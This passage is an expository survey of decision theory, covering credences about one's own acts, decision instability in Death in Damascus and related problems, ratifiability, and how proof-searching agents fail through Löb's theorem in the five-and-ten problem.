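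Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure an act credence in principle. The woman agrees to trade a $1 ticket on coffee at a fixed price without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the agreement gives her no reason to favour either drink. Suppose her credence in drinking coffee is 0.1. At a price of $0.30, she expects to gain $0.20 if she has to sell and lose $0.20 if she has to buy. If she judges the agreement by the less favourable of these expectations, she will accept it only at $0.10, where she expects no loss either way. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant of which side they will take, and that under some other rules for choosing in such ignorance she would refuse even at $0.10.

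### Whether act credences have any use

Levi replies that the betting argument always assumed that credences determine betting rates. On his view, an agent can have credences about her own acts that don't determine betting rates, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn had argued similarly that an agent chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". For example, a high probability that the woman will drink coffee doesn't make her like it more.

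Even a useless credence need not disappear, however. The woman with the wine list may have based this morning's 70% credence on her past orders. If so, she still remembers them when the waiter arrives, and starting to think about wine gives her no evidence against the figure. Hájek points out that losing the credence would violate conditionalization, and that if she foresees the loss, she also violates Reflection.

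In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) consider such gaps harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75% confident that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. She spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. The example shows that ordinary reasoning can leave gaps in a person's credences. But unlike Marple, the woman with the wine list has no new evidence to take into account, so something else must explain why deliberation would create a gap.

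Act credences may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that they help an agent avoid spending time on options she is very unlikely to take. Hájek describes someone who is torn between job offers from two universities when the dean of one raises the salary by $10,000. She would naturally think she has become more likely to accept that offer, even though she hasn't decided. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation. This is a reasonable reply to both examples, since the agent could evaluate her options without the credence.

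The philosopher James Joyce accepts act credences but agrees that they should not serve as reasons. He thinks it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should." The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* questions whether this is always a fallacy. Bob is a rebel who does whatever others think he probably won't do. If he enjoys proving predictions wrong, including his own, then his belief about what he will probably do affects how much he would enjoy each option, and he can sensibly take it into account. But he may then be unable to form an accurate prediction, because if he concludes that he will probably stay at home, he goes out, and vice versa.

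### Freedom and self-fulfilling beliefs

Many people find the strong thesis plausible because of how it feels to be free. Drawing on Kant, they distinguish the standpoint of an observer, who treats an action as an event to predict, from that of the person deciding, who treats it as something to justify and bring about. They argue that someone who asks how likely she is to order red is thinking of herself as an object moved by causes, and that she can't do this while also thinking of the choice as her own.

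Hájek replies that people often predict their friends' choices without denying that their friends are free, and that people also predict what they themselves will freely choose next Tuesday. Huw Price had argued that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will do, or that her authority over her own actions overrides any such evidence. Hájek thinks that this authority gives her more evidence than anyone else has, since she may notice that she is slightly inclined towards one option when nobody else can.

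Liu and Price defend a narrower claim, based on Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge. Someone who wants to know whether she believed yesterday that it would rain tries to remember her state of mind. If she wants to know whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. Moran calls her present belief "transparent" to the question of whether it is raining. Liu and Price say the same of present choices. If the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today, the guest can answer the second question only by answering the first. On this view, he can learn what he will do by deciding, but while he is deciding he can't also investigate his own behaviour to find out.

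Joyce reaches a similar position with a different argument. Suppose an agent is sure that if she decides to do something, she will do it. Her beliefs about what she will do then depend on her beliefs about what she will decide, which Joyce thinks are self-fulfilling. As red begins to look better to her than white, she becomes more confident that she will decide on red. That confidence is evidence that she will, and when it reaches certainty, she has decided. Because the belief helps to make itself true, it isn't wishful thinking, as a similar belief about the weather would be. A deliberating agent may therefore set aside her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, adds that the agent can create new evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation between her act and the state of the world.

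According to Liu and Price, Joyce's disagreement with Levi is mostly about words. Joyce and Levi both think that an agent settles what she will do by deciding, and that her past record doesn't bind her. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a partial belief about what one will do, while Levi and others reserve "belief" for states that are responsive to independent evidence. The word "agent" is similarly ambiguous. If a man's phone predicts his breakfast order, he can look up a probability for his own choice, but whether *he* has that credence depends on whether one counts the phone as part of him.

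This account of the dispute between Joyce and Levi is convincing, but it doesn't extend to Hájek's disagreement with Liu and Price. Hájek thinks the woman with the wine list may keep a credence based on her past orders while she deliberates, whereas Liu and Price think deliberation excludes such a credence. They would still disagree if they defined all their terms the same way.

### When the prediction is about something difficult

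In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction without eliminating it. She considers someone who is thinking about running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. In another version, the runner would certainly do the training but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova argues that the runner should view them differently because sticking to her training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. If the runner treats her persistence as a matter of luck, she makes a factual mistake and may also cause herself to fail.

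Her record still matters, because it is evidence that the training will be hard. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try it alone in a stressful month, when he should have arranged some support. Vavova sketches two ways the runner could respect the statistics without simply adopting them. She might be more confident of success than the 30% chance warrants, or she might treat the figure as weaker evidence than lottery odds. The first would break the widely accepted rule that credences should match known chances. Vavova does not specify how much the runner may adjust the figure in either case, so the runner cannot yet use either sketch to decide whether an entry fee is worth paying. Levi could accept much of this example, because the training consists of later choices, which he allows the runner to predict when she decides whether to enter.

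In the draft *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) looks at cases where people confidently predict a choice they also have good reason to make. She proposes replacing the two standpoints with two questions. A person answers "Will I adopt the child?" with evidence about what will happen, and "Shall I adopt the child?" with reasons for or against adopting. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, but a person can consider both.

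To answer the objection that anyone who is certain she will adopt has already decided, Hieronymi imagines someone who is certain only because a trusted friend, who knows her well, has told her that she will. She does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, so she goes on thinking. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she does not need to suspend her belief in the prediction, since her progress, if anything, confirms it.

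In a more fanciful case, a man pays neuroscientists to make sure he decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning he decides to stay on the sofa, though he remains confident that they will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he might as well go, and goes. He could decide for himself without losing his confidence that he would go.

Hieronymi explains these cases by distinguishing an outcome that is certain from one that a decision can't affect. Everyone is certain to die eventually, whatever they decide. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness that she can do nothing to change, so deciding whether to fall ill would be pointless even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain, but it depends on the woman's decision, so she still has to decide. If this is right, the weak thesis is false. Hájek similarly argues against Levi that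 someone who is certain she won't choose the white wine can still choose it.

Even if Levi insisted that the woman has only a very high credence and that refusing must remain possible, a credence of 0.95 based on her friend's testimony would refute the strong thesis. It would also count against Liu and Price, because she has it while deliberating and did not get it by deciding. The adoption case is more persuasive than the walk because it does not raise the question of whether the man's choice is really his own if someone else arranged it.

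Hieronymi thinks the problem arises when a person predicts a choice she thinks she shouldn't make. She discusses two versions of Stephen White's example of Pierre, who expects to eventually betray a friend's secret. In one, he reveals it now to impress some popular people, since he will probably tell someone anyway. In the other, he reveals it now because revealing it later would do much more damage. Pierre relies on a prediction of his own weakness in both versions, but he uses it as an excuse for the disloyalty he predicts only in the first.

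### What decision theories need

If an agent can be certain of her choice before she makes it, EDT faces the division by zero that Soares and Fallenstein pointed out. The weak thesis would have prevented this by ruling out such certainty. Without that thesis, EDT needs conditional credences that aren't defined by the ratio formula, just as it would if the strong thesis were true. The problem is more pressing for a program that can prove which act it will choose.

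Although no act credences appear in CDT's formula, Hájek notes that an agent's credences in the causal hypotheses may depend on what she expects to do. Carl's did in Newcomb's problem, though this didn't affect his choice. In other problems, this dependence can change which option is best, and some versions of CDT have the agent revise her act credences repeatedly as she deliberates. If the strong thesis is true, she has no act credences to start from, so she can't use CDT to decide what to do.

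## Options that become worse as the agent expects to choose them

If an agent that follows CDT can have act credences while it deliberates, then in some problems each option may look worse to the agent as it becomes more confident that it will choose that option. Philosophers call this decision instability.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, one of those that introduced CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019) traces versions of the story to the ninth century in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*.

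Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book lists the city he is in tomorrow. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he should think that his appointment is there and that he would be safer in Damascus. If he therefore expects to stay in Damascus, he should think that he would be safer in Aleppo.

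Some numbers make this easier to follow. A woman in the man's position knows that Death's forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever city she chooses. Survival is worth 1,000 to her, death is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 160. Let *p* be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be there is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. CDT uses this credence to evaluate both options:

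EU(Aleppo) = 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) − 160 = 740 − 800*p*

EU(Damascus) = 1,000 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 100 + 800*p*

| *p* | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Aleppo | Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 740 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 580 | 260 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 420 | 420 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 260 | 580 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −60 | 900 |

Whether she is sure she will stay or sure she will go, the other option looks far better. The two are equal only at *p* = 0.4.

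EDT avoids the instability because it evaluates each option assuming she takes it. If she goes to Aleppo, her 10% chance of surviving is worth 100 and the journey subtracts 160, so going is worth 100 − 160 = −60. Staying is worth 100 because she has the same chance of surviving without the journey, so under EDT she should stay.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, proposed that an agent should choose in the light of the credences she expects to have at the end of deliberation, when she has made up her mind. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. In symbols, A is ratifiable if, for every option B,

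EU(A | she has decided on A) ≥ EU(B | she has decided on A)

The right-hand side makes sense because people can decide on one thing and then do another. The agent's decision is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and once she takes it into account, changing course at the last minute gives her no further evidence.

Under Jeffrey's test, a follower of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whichever option she has decided on, taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better than taking one, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

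The test doesn't help the woman in Damascus, because neither option is ratifiable. If she has decided on Aleppo, going there is worth −60 and staying is worth 900. If she has decided on Damascus, staying is worth 100 and going to Aleppo is worth 740.

Even when only one option is ratifiable, it can be a bad one. Suppose she can also surrender to Death on the spot, which means certain death and is worth 0. If Death predicted that she would surrender, he has prepared an agonizing end for her in both cities, worth −500. Once she has decided to surrender, fleeing to either city is worth at most 0.9 × (−500) + 0.1 × 1,000 = −350. Surrender is therefore ratifiable, and no other option is, even though staying in Damascus would give her a 10% chance of living.

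Ellery Eells tried to reconcile EDT with CDT by another route. In a case like Susan's, where smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause, Eells argued that the underlying condition can influence a person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows what those are, smoking gives her no further evidence of the condition, and EDT lets her smoke. Simon Huttegger later modelled how an agent might gradually acquire this self-knowledge by deliberating. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) shows that in Newcomb's problem such an agent always ends up taking both boxes, whatever the details of the deliberation. In Death in Damascus, the outcome depends on those details. A deliberating follower of EDT often reaches a firm decision where a follower of CDT would remain undecided, and Khan concludes that the two theories can be reconciled there only with questionable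 extra assumptions.

### Deliberation in steps

Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that generates its own evidence. The agent evaluates her options, becomes more confident that she will take the one that looks better, revises her beliefs about the world accordingly, and evaluates the options again. Skyrms requires only that the process "seek the good", which means that she becomes more confident of an act only if it looks better than what she currently expects from the problem as a whole. For two options, Khan gives a simple rule of this kind, in which *p* changes continuously at a rate proportional to the difference in expected utility:

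d*p*/d*t* ∝ EU(Aleppo) − EU(Damascus)

If she deliberates in separate steps, the corresponding rule is

new *p* = *p* + *k* × [EU(Aleppo) − EU(Damascus)] = *p* + *k* × (640 − 1,600*p*)

where *k* measures how strongly she reacts. Suppose she starts at *p* = 0.6. Aleppo is then worth 260 and Damascus 580, a difference of −320. If *k* is 1/4,000, *p* falls by 0.08 to 0.52. The table follows her through four steps for this and two larger values of *k*.

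| Step | *k* = 1/4,000 | *k* = 1/1,000 | *k* = 1/800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.280 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.357 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.600 |

With the smallest *k* she approaches 0.4 from above. With the middle one she overshoots 0.4 each time but still gets closer. With the largest she swings between 0.6 and 0.2 forever. Armendt notes that continuous deliberation of this kind always settles in Death in Damascus, and that deliberation in steps will too if the adjustments shrink suitably over time.

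At *p* = 0.4 the options are equally good, so she has no reason to revise her beliefs further. This equilibrium is stable, because if *p* rose to 0.45, Aleppo would be worth 380 and Damascus 460, which would push *p* back down. But the equilibrium is only a state of belief, so she still has to choose between the two cities.

### What to do at the equilibrium

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that a rational person should choose from the equilibrium. Arntzenius argues that an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences, even for a moment, and so must always be in equilibrium. He regards Skyrms's process as a "crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium exists. In his view, someone who acts in equilibrium with a credence of 0.4 that she will go to Aleppo performs a mixed act, with a 40% chance of going and a 60% chance of staying.

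Joyce argues that an agent should use any free information that bears on her decision. While she leans toward one option, her leaning is free information about where Death is. She stops learning anything new from it only at the equilibrium. Joyce thinks she should evaluate her options using the beliefs she has at that point, and since the options are then tied, she may pick either.

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. CDT evaluates the options at every moment of deliberation, using the agent's beliefs at that moment. If the last caravan is leaving and the woman's *p* is still 0.6, she should stay in Damascus, and her choice is not irrational. If she had thought longer, she would have lost the chance to go. Armendt adds that the equilibrium can be very hard to find when a problem has uneven payoffs, so requiring anyone to find it is demanding. In practice, a person who sees that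 her deliberation will end in a tie can stop deliberating and "just pick".

These philosophers also disagree about regret. Whichever city the woman chooses, she can foresee wishing she had chosen the other. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act, but Armendt and Joyce don't, since in this problem it would count against everything she can do.

### Why she can't expect 420

At the equilibrium, CDT values each city at 420. But once she has acted, she will expect only 100 if she stayed and −60 if she went. She can work out in advance that the average, weighted by her credences in the two acts, is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−60) = 36. Death is right 90% of the time whatever she does, so her credence that she will survive is 0.1 throughout, but CDT gets 420 by using a 58% chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 42% chance in Damascus.

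The gap arises because CDT uses her beliefs about Death from before she knows which city she will choose, and those beliefs change when she learns what she has done. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that once an agent conditionalizes on her own act, her credences about what that act would cause collapse into the conditional credences that EDT uses. Here the collapse lowers her expected value from 420 to 100 or −60.

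A forecast of 420 would be accurate if she broke the tie in a way Death couldn't foresee. But then he would be right only 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 51.6% of the time. If he is right 90% of the time, he must be able to predict how she will break the tie. Schwarz similarly objects that Skyrms's model treats the step from indecision to action as a matter of chance, at least from the agent's perspective, which becomes implausible if someone can predict the result.

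*Death in Damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum, shows how a seller can use the gap to take the agent's money. She chooses a city while deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays out if she survives. In the present version, a ticket that pays $10 is worth $5.80 to her if she is going to Aleppo and $4.20 if she is staying, so she will buy it for $4 either way. Once she has chosen a city, she thinks the ticket is worth $1, so the seller can buy it back for $1.50 and keep $2.50.

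She could toss a coin, but that doesn't help in every version of the problem. Harper pointed out that when the journey costs nothing, as in the original story, letting a fair coin decide between the two acts is ratifiable even though neither act is. But Paul Weirich had already described a version in which this fails, because Death knows if the man randomizes and comes to find him wherever he is. Armendt warns more generally against solving a decision problem by adding an option to it.

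Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, adds the option on purpose. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin whose result not even Death can predict. The woman goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails, so she survives with probability 0.5 wherever Death is waiting. The toss is worth 500 − 80 = 420 before the fee, where the 80 accounts for the 50% chance of making the journey. Staying in Damascus is worth only 100 by EDT's calculation, so a follower of EDT would pay up to 320 for the toss.

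A follower of CDT would pay nothing for the coin. When the formulas for the two cities are added, *p* cancels out and the total is 840, so at least one city is always worth 420 or more. This means that whatever she believes about Death, one of the cities looks at least as good as the coin, even before the fee. She therefore refuses to pay for a 50% chance of survival and takes a 10% chance for free.

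### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT sometimes recommends plainly irrational acts. In one of his cases, which Isaacs and Levinstein also discuss, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and quite confident that he isn't one. CDT holds this last belief fixed and recommends pressing. Egan thinks Paul obviously shouldn't press.

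The following numbers are not Egan's. Pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks that 90% of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who don't. When he is sure he won't press, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. When he is sure he will, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. At the equilibrium, his credences that he will press and that he is a psychopath are both 1/11, and pressing is worth 0.

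Joyce would therefore deny that CDT recommends that Paul press. Paul's first calculation ignores the freely available evidence of his own inclination to press. Once he has used it, the options are tied and he may do either. Armendt responds similarly to another of Egan's cases, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival and knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. CDT recommends shooting while Mary thinks she is healthy, and refraining once her inclination to shoot makes her think she has the lesion. On this account, Egan uses Mary's later beliefs to criticize the earlier advice. Armendt also suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping deliberation after one step. If Mary went on, she would notice that deciding to refrain is evidence that she would hit her rival if she shot.

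This answers the charge that CDT firmly recommends pressing or shooting, but not the complaint that it permits them. At his equilibrium Paul may "just pick", and if he picks the button, he will immediately expect −89. If he leaves it alone, he will expect 0 and think he has missed a gain of 8.9. The moment of action is also not an arbitrary place to stop deliberating, because Paul has to live with the result from then on. Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may explain the intuition in Mary's case. That explanation is less convincing for Paul, because −89 and 0 are utilities, which are already supposed to include how much he minds a loss.

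Ahmed defends pressing more directly, arguing that it isn't always irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this is at best an incomplete defence of CDT, since CDT always prescribes pressing and Egan only has to show that pressing is sometimes irrational. Joyce and Armendt would deny that CDT always prescribes pressing. In a version where Paul is unsure of his own preferences, self-confident CDT advises him not to press, because pressing looks bad given either of the preferences he might have.

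Several recent theories evaluate options by their causal effects, as CDT does, but also by how badly each option would compare with the alternatives once the agent had chosen it. J. Dmitri Gallow and David James Barnett have proposed such theories, and Barnett speaks of degrees of ratifiability. Abelard Podgorski's theory compares options in pairs, as in a tournament. In the simplest version, the agent should choose the option that falls least far short of the alternatives. Paul falls short by 89 if he presses and by 8.9 if he refrains, so he should refrain. The woman falls short by 900 − (−60) = 960 if she goes to Aleppo and by 740 − 100 = 640 if she stays, so she should stay. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes doesn't fall short at all.

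This agrees with most people's judgment about Paul and keeps CDT's advice about Newcomb's problem. With more than two options, however, the answer can depend on how one compares them. Suppose the merchant charges 200 for the coin toss, and the woman would think Death equally likely to be in either city if she bought it. Buying the toss would then be worth 220 and staying in Damascus 500, so buying falls short of its best alternative by 280. Staying falls short of its best alternative, going to Aleppo, by 640. Buying has the smaller shortfall, so by this measure she should buy the toss. But if she compares only staying and buying, staying falls short by 120 and buying by 280, so she should stay.

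### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed also devised Newcomb insurance, a problem in which an agent makes two choices and CDT's advice about the plan conflicts with its advice about the second choice. She first takes either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and an empty transparent one. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are as follows.

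| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The first plan pays $50 less than the fourth, and the third pays $50 less than the second, whatever the prediction was. If the participant uses CDT to choose a whole plan, she will therefore plan to bet "wrong". But suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. Once she has taken her boxes, a bet on "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5 and a bet on "wrong" is worth −$5, so she will abandon her plan.

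In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) points out that she also has trouble choosing the plan. Let *x* be her credence that the predictor expected one box. Taking one and betting "wrong" is worth $75, while taking both and betting "wrong" is worth $200*x* − $25. If she is about to take both, *x* is 0.2 and taking both is worth $15. If she is about to take one, *x* is 0.8 and taking both is worth $135. As in Damascus, each choice looks worse than the other when she is about to make it.

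If she foresees that she will bet "right", the instability disappears. Taking one box is then worth $200*x* − $75 and taking both is worth $25, so she should take one if *x* is above 0.5. Leaning towards one box raises *x*, which makes one box look even better. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call decisions of this kind self-reinforcing, and decisions like the one in Damascus self-frustrating. Here her first impression of what the predictor expected determines what she does, and she ends up with a plan when another would have paid $50 more whatever he expected. A standard complaint against one-boxers in Newcomb's problem is that they could have done better whatever was in the box. Ahmed replies that the same is true of someone who follows CDT in Newcomb insurance.

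Neal replies that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance by ordinary means. Suppose a participant is choosing between the two plans that bet "wrong". A display shows "1" or "2", she can change it by pressing a button, and whatever it shows when a hidden timer runs out becomes her choice. Whenever it has shown one number for a while, the other begins to look better and she presses the button, so she spends about half the time on each. Exactly when she presses depends on things like an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. A predictor who can't foresee these will be right only half the time, but the problem requires more than 75% accuracy.

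Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could do better. If there is such a simulation, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Averaged over the two possibilities, taking one box and betting "right" is worth about $125 if her counterpart does the same, and no other plan would then be better. CDT and EDT both recommend it, and she will have no reason to change her bet later. But Neal doubts that any simulation could stay accurate in an unstable problem, where tiny errors might grow.

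The argument works for participants who vacillate. It is weaker against Ahmed's own use of the case, because a predictor might well anticipate the participant who foresees her later bet. She also follows CDT, but she does not vacillate. Neal suggests that she would stop trusting her choice once she noticed it rested on a first impression, but doesn't develop the point.

### A fault in the rule, or a problem with no stable answer

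Gibbard and Harper accepted that neither choice in Death in Damascus is ratifiable, but did not count this against CDT. They thought some situations leave a rational person without a stable choice. Armendt agrees that the instability is no fault in the theory. An adviser is at fault for changing his advice if he has no reason to, but not if he is responding to news. Arntzenius and Joyce also defend CDT, but they think such problems have a stable answer, the equilibrium.

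Others blame the rule. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells hold that a decision rule should use only quantities to which the agent has stable access. By their definition, as Neal quotes it, an agent has stable access to a quantity only if there is an option that she is in a position to know maximizes it, and she would still be in a position to know this if she took that option. In Newcomb's problem, she has stable access to causal expected utility, because taking both boxes maximizes it and still does after she has chosen. In Damascus she doesn't, because each city stops maximizing causal expected utility as soon as she chooses to go there.

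Their main example is the Frustrater, who has divided $100 between two boxes. The agent may take either box or an envelope containing $40. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. At least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope, but people who take a box usually find it empty. Solomon argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that a risk-averse follower of CDT has a good reason to take the envelope. Solomon does not claim that this covers every case, and considers how causalists should respond to pure instability an open problem.

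Levinstein and Soares go further in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and argue that problems like this one are fatal to both CDT and EDT. They prefer functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of its decision rule that would have the best results. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this theory needs no ratifiability test.

Refusing the merchant's coin is stronger evidence against CDT than the instability is, since changing one's mind in response to new evidence is reasonable and a tie is an acceptable end to deliberation. The woman's refusal is stable, because no belief about Death would lead her to pay, and it reduces her chance of survival from 50% to 10%. Her best defence is close to Neal's argument. If she wavers between the cities and finally picks one in a way that nobody can foresee, her choice is already unpredictable and she would be foolish to buy a coin. But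 she can't both rely on this defence and believe that Death is right 90% of the time. If she goes to Aleppo 40% of the time, unpredictably, he can be right at most 60% of the time, by always expecting her to stay. Neal leaves open whether the argument about Newcomb insurance extends to other unstable problems.

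## Agents that prove what they will do

The woman in Damascus has to guess which city she will choose, but a computer program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do before it acts. This knowledge can lead it to choose badly even when nothing about the world is uncertain.

These programs choose by searching for proofs. Each program can read its own code and the code of the world around it, and it uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode statements about what a program returns as statements about numbers, so PA can prove some of them. A stands for the act the program takes and U for the payoff. For each act *a*, the program looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = *a*, then U = *u*", then takes the act with the highest proved payoff.

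This design handles Newcomb's problem well. If the predictor fills the boxes by running a copy of the program, PA can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Nobody has to tell the program that the predictor is running a copy of it, since that follows from the code.

### Conditionals about acts not taken

In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. If Anna stays home tonight, then "if Anna goes to the party, she will meet the Pope" is true, and so is "if Anna goes to the party, she will not meet the Pope". A system that can prove p is false can prove "if p, then q" for any q.

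A program that knows what it will do therefore can't use such conditionals to compare its options. If PA proves that the program won't take a $10 bill, PA also proves that taking the bill yields $10, that it yields nothing, and that it yields $1 million. An agent that follows EDT divides by zero here, so it can't assign a value to taking the bill. A proof-searching program can assign any value, depending on which proof it finds first.

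### Löb's theorem

In the worst cases, the program comes to know what it will do only because of how it would respond to a proof about it. These cases depend on a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P", and PA ⊢ P for the claim that PA does in fact prove P. PA can express □P as a sentence about numbers and reason about it. Löb's theorem is then

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P

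By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if PA can prove it, then PA can prove P. PA therefore proves □P → P only for sentences that it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every P, since mathematicians trust its proofs.

The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's proof to a paradoxical argument for the existence of Santa Claus, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's proof replaces truth with provability, using a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then P", and it also proves that S is provable, so it proves P. By hypothesis, P is true if PA proves it, so P is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if S is provable, then P". That is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. It therefore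 also proves that S is provable, and P follows.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a program whose only goal is money and that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. The program has three instructions.

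1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5, then U = *x*, and if A = 10, then U = *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. If there is no such proof, take the $10.

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although it looks as though it will find no proof that favours the $5 and will take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

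1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The search then finds a proof of P, unless it has already stopped at another proof that favours the $5.
3. In either case the program takes the $5, so A = 5.
4. The world pays $5, so "if A = 5, then U = 5" is true.
5. A is not 10, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true as well.
6. Therefore P is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning from the definitions of the two programs, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P without the supposition in step 1. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

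Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no false step, and P is true. The mistake is to treat "if A = 10, then U = 0" as information about what the program would get by taking the $10 bill, when the statement is true only because the program doesn't take it. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the program's reasoning contains no error for it to find.

The post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the program's rule to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I will take the $5". Löb's theorem applies directly to this rule, and would apply equally well if the rule named any other act.

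### What the program must know about its search

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* disputes the move from "P is provable" to "the program takes the $5". The search might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop. To rule this out, the program would have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier, but it can't prove in general that its system is free of contradictions. If the program ignores every proof except the one that favours the $5, it has been built to take the $5, and its failure is not very interesting.

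Demski and Garrabrant's program ignores proofs that favour the $10, so the derivation is valid for it. They admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. For a program that treats both bills alike, the critic is right that the argument needs further facts about the proof search. Otherwise, the same argument would also prove that the program takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

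Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, studies a program with an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether PA proves a given sentence. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of decision rules that proof-searching programs were meant to make precise.) For each act, the program checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the act yields. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. He shows that the program's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each act. Applied to the two bills, with ties going to the $10, his result gives the following.

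| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the top row, suppose PA proves that the program won't take the $10. PA then proves that taking the $10 yields 0, and the program records 0 for the $10 because it tries 0 first. The program records 5 for the $5, so it doesn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program won't take the $10. In the middle row, a similar argument shows that the program won't take the $5, so it makes the right choice but for a spurious reason.

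A real program has no oracle and must stop searching at some point. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P with n symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? The answer would help show how long a program can search before it is at risk.

### A valid proof from a bad source

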